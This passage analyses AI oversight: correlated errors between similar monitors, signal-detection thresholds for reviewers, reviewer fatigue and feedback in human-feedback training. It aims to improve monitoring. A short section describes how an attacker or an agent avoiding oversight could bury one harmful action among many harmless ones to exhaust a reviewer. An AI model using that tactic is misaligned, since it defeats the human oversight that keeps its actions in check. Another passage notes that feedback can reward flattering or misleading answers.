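A monitor built from a similar model is most likely to miss flaws that come from something both models learned. If an AI misreads a price on a web page by chance, the same model may catch the error on a second check. But if it has learned a false explanation of how cells divide, a copy of it will probably fail to flag the error.

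Improving the models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions didn't seem to be the main reason. Changing the type of AI may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who set the correct answers, but the data couldn't separate them.

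Several monitors that share errors can also look more convincing than they should. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine AI judges together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Nine independent monitors, each with a d' of 1.68, could reach a combined d' of about 5, but two could reach only about 2.4. In one of Sorkin's experiments, people gave slightly too much weight to groups of advisers who agreed, even when those groups provided no more information than others. A reviewer who sees nine matching flags could easily give them too much weight as well.

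Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, which is hard when the AI knows more than its reviewers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check detects the shared error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, making its answers consistent but wrong, and the check misses the error.

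### When should reviewers lean towards rejection?

Reviewers can be right to be suspicious when flaws are rare but very harmful. Suppose 1 percent of outputs are flawed, a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct decisions have no added value. The formula for beta* then gives 99 × 1/200, or about 0.5, so the reviewer should reject an output even when the evidence is somewhat more typical of a sound output than of a flawed one.

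For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, the best criterion is then −0.47. (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) also derive the rule for finding it in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*.) The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost:

| Policy | Flaws missed (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 9,900) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
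| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Neutral criterion (c = 0) | 23 | 2,240 | 6,780 |
| Best criterion (c = −0.47) | 11 | 3,850 | 6,080 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Using the best criterion instead of the neutral one means rejecting about 140 more sound outputs for each extra flaw caught. That is worthwhile because missing one flaw is as bad as rejecting 200 sound outputs.

One objection to this policy is that it throws away 39 percent of the AI's good work and will exhaust the people who have to deal with the rejections. The formula can take the lost work into account. If accepting a sound output gains three times what a false alarm loses, the stakes on each sound output rise from 1 to 4. beta* becomes about 2 and the best c is +0.46, so the reviewer should lean towards acceptance. At this base rate, the reviewer should lean towards rejection only if the stakes on a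 flawed output are more than 99 times those on a sound one. That is more likely when rejection means a quick second check than when it means discarding the work.

Exhaustion lowers d'. If the extra work reduced this reviewer's d' from 1.5 to 1.0, the total cost would be about 8,040 even with the best criterion for that d', compared with 6,780 for a fresh reviewer with a neutral criterion. A fall to about 1.3 would cancel the whole benefit of suspicion. An organisation that asks its reviewers to be more suspicious should check whether their judgment gets worse.

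For very weak reviewers, the same formula gives extreme results. With a d' of 0.3 and the original costs, the best criterion is about −2.3, which means rejecting about 99 percent of all outputs. If a miss costs only 50 times as much as a false alarm, the best policy is to accept about 99 percent of them. In both cases the reviewer's opinion of each output hardly affects the decision, so the important question is whether the organisation should be using the AI for this task at all.

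In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled how limited attention affects people who approve an AI agent's actions. An automated guard scored 125 actions, such as deleting files, and sent risky ones to a reviewer. The penalty for allowing the most dangerous actions was 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. When the calculation left out fatigue, the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer.

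The simulation then assumed that the reviewer is perfect for a certain number of checks, after which the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further check, down to 20 percent. The safest policy was now to send only part of the work:

| Checks before fatigue sets in | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed if everything is sent |
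|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These percentages are not estimates for real teams, because Turan assumed a fatigue curve instead of measuring one, chose difficult actions, and used one person's labels of what counts as dangerous. The result still shows that more human checking can make a system less safe if each check uses up attention that later checks need.

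An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one harmful action with many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful action through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that sent only 26 percent, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had used about 100 harmless actions. A capable agent trying to avoid oversight might be able to do the same.

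### What happens to training from human feedback?

Reviewers' decisions can also shape future AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge an AI's outputs, and training makes the AI more likely to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good, including misleading or flattering ones.

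The effect of suspicion depends on how reviewers give feedback. If they label each output "approve" or "reject", a general warning like the one in the opening example raises the share of sound outputs labelled "reject" from 23 to 40 percent. If the company trains only on approved outputs, it loses those good examples. If only some reviewers saw the warning, outputs can also seem better or worse depending on who judged them.

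A uniform rise in suspicion does not affect comparisons of two answers. If the evidence of a flaw is x in one answer and y in the other, and a warning adds the same amount s to both, the difference is (x + s) − (y + s), which is still x − y. The reviewer with a d' of 1.5 picks the sound answer over the flawed one about 86 percent of the time, with or without the warning. (Comparisons have their own weakness, since they can't record that both answers are bad.)

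The suspicion no longer cancels if only one answer carries a critique. Suppose a critique adds half a standard deviation of suspicion to its answer but gives the reviewer no useful information:

| Which answer carries the critique | Sound answer chosen, reviewer's d' of 1.5 | Sound answer chosen, reviewer's d' of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, or both | 86% | 58% |
| The flawed one | 92% | 71% |
| The sound one | 76% | 44% |

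When the critique is on the sound answer, the weak reviewer prefers the flawed one more than half the time. If an AI critic tends to object to a certain kind of sound answer, such as one that makes surprising claims, training could teach the AI being reviewed to avoid that kind of answer. A company can reduce this risk by showing critiques of both answers or neither, although two critiques won't cancel out if one is much more persuasive. It should also record which answers had critiques, to measure the critiques' effect.

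All of this follows from the theory, which assumes that a general warning makes reviewers equally suspicious of every answer. A warning about invented citations would not raise suspicion equally if only one of the two answers contained citations. An experiment could test the assumption by collecting both approvals and comparisons from the same reviewers, with and without a warning.

### Which designs are likely to help?

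Experiments support using an AI's confidence to choose what people review. For at least some tasks, they also support giving reviewers evidence without a verdict. Some experimental evidence supports having people judge before they see advice. Reporting a monitor's error rates and using planted errors as feedback are supported more by argument than by experiments.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two approaches, showing AI help to reviewers and dividing the work between people and AI. It warns that reviewers may defer to a persuasive AI. Jain and colleagues tested both approaches. To divide the work, they kept the AI's answer for sentences where it was confident and used the majority vote of people working without help for the other 280. Accuracy rose from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent. They chose a confidence cutoff that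 worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

This method leaves the AI's confident mistakes unreviewed. By the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them among the sentences that people never saw. An organisation that uses scores to choose what people review should therefore also have reviewers check a random sample of the rest.

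Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence on the uncertain sentences did not significantly improve their accuracy. Showing them only its search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. With this evidence, accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and people did no worse when it was wrong (64 percent, compared with 61.5 without the evidence). If we count disagreeing with a wrong verdict as a hit, d' rose from about 0.86 to 1.18, so the evidence seems to have improved people's judgment.

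Hiding the verdict did little harm here, because the AI was often wrong on these sentences. Evidence may help reviewers less as the AI's work becomes more advanced and harder for them to follow.

The benefit of evidence did not last either. At first, combining the AI's confident answers with majority votes from people who saw evidence gave 91.3 percent accuracy overall, but those people had more practice than the unaided group behind the 89.3 percent figure, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers later retested people from the same pool, individuals working alone had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set. Evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Organisations should retest their alerts as reviewers gain experience.

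Asking reviewers to judge an output before they see a flag can keep their errors more independent of the monitor's. It also lets the organisation measure how well reviewers tell good outputs from bad on their own, and decide how much weight to give their judgment. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. But people can also rely on advice less because they trust all of it less, so that result alone doesn't prove that they got better at spotting wrong advice. Judging every output without flags also takes time, and reviewers lose the flags' help in deciding where to look.

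The argument for reporting a monitor's error rates is that reviewers can't weigh a flag properly without knowing how often flags are right at the real base rate. Reporting them probably isn't enough by itself. People in the dot-sorting experiments knew how accurate their aid was but still shifted their criteria only about half as far as they should have. In the fact-checking experiments, people relied too much on a verdict even when they saw a fairly accurate confidence score beside it. The organisation may make better use of the error rates than reviewers do, for example by setting the monitor's threshold.

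A team could decide which of these measures it needs by using the oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues, in which successful monitoring requires reviewers to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Checkable evidence helps provide the information, a mark on the suspicious step helps reviewers notice it, and error rates help them interpret it. Gaube and colleagues also recommend feedback on past outcomes to help with interpretation, but their framework is a set of expert proposals that they did not test.

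Planted errors could provide that feedback, since reviewers rarely learn about the real flaws they miss. Reviewers should also get feedback on sound outputs, because in the visual search experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased false alarms as well as hits. People can only plant mistakes they understand, and this limit matters more as AI improves, because the most dangerous flaws may be ones nobody on the team would recognise. A monitor that catches every planted error may still miss errors made by an AI built much like it.

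An organisation can test whichever design it chooses on its own reviewers. Langer and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers would oversee the AI for a set period while researchers measured whether they caught its errors and overrode it accurately. They contrast this with a checklist, which an auditor might use to confirm that reviewers have heard about over-trust and that the system has a stop button. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not carry over to other tasks, so Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive.
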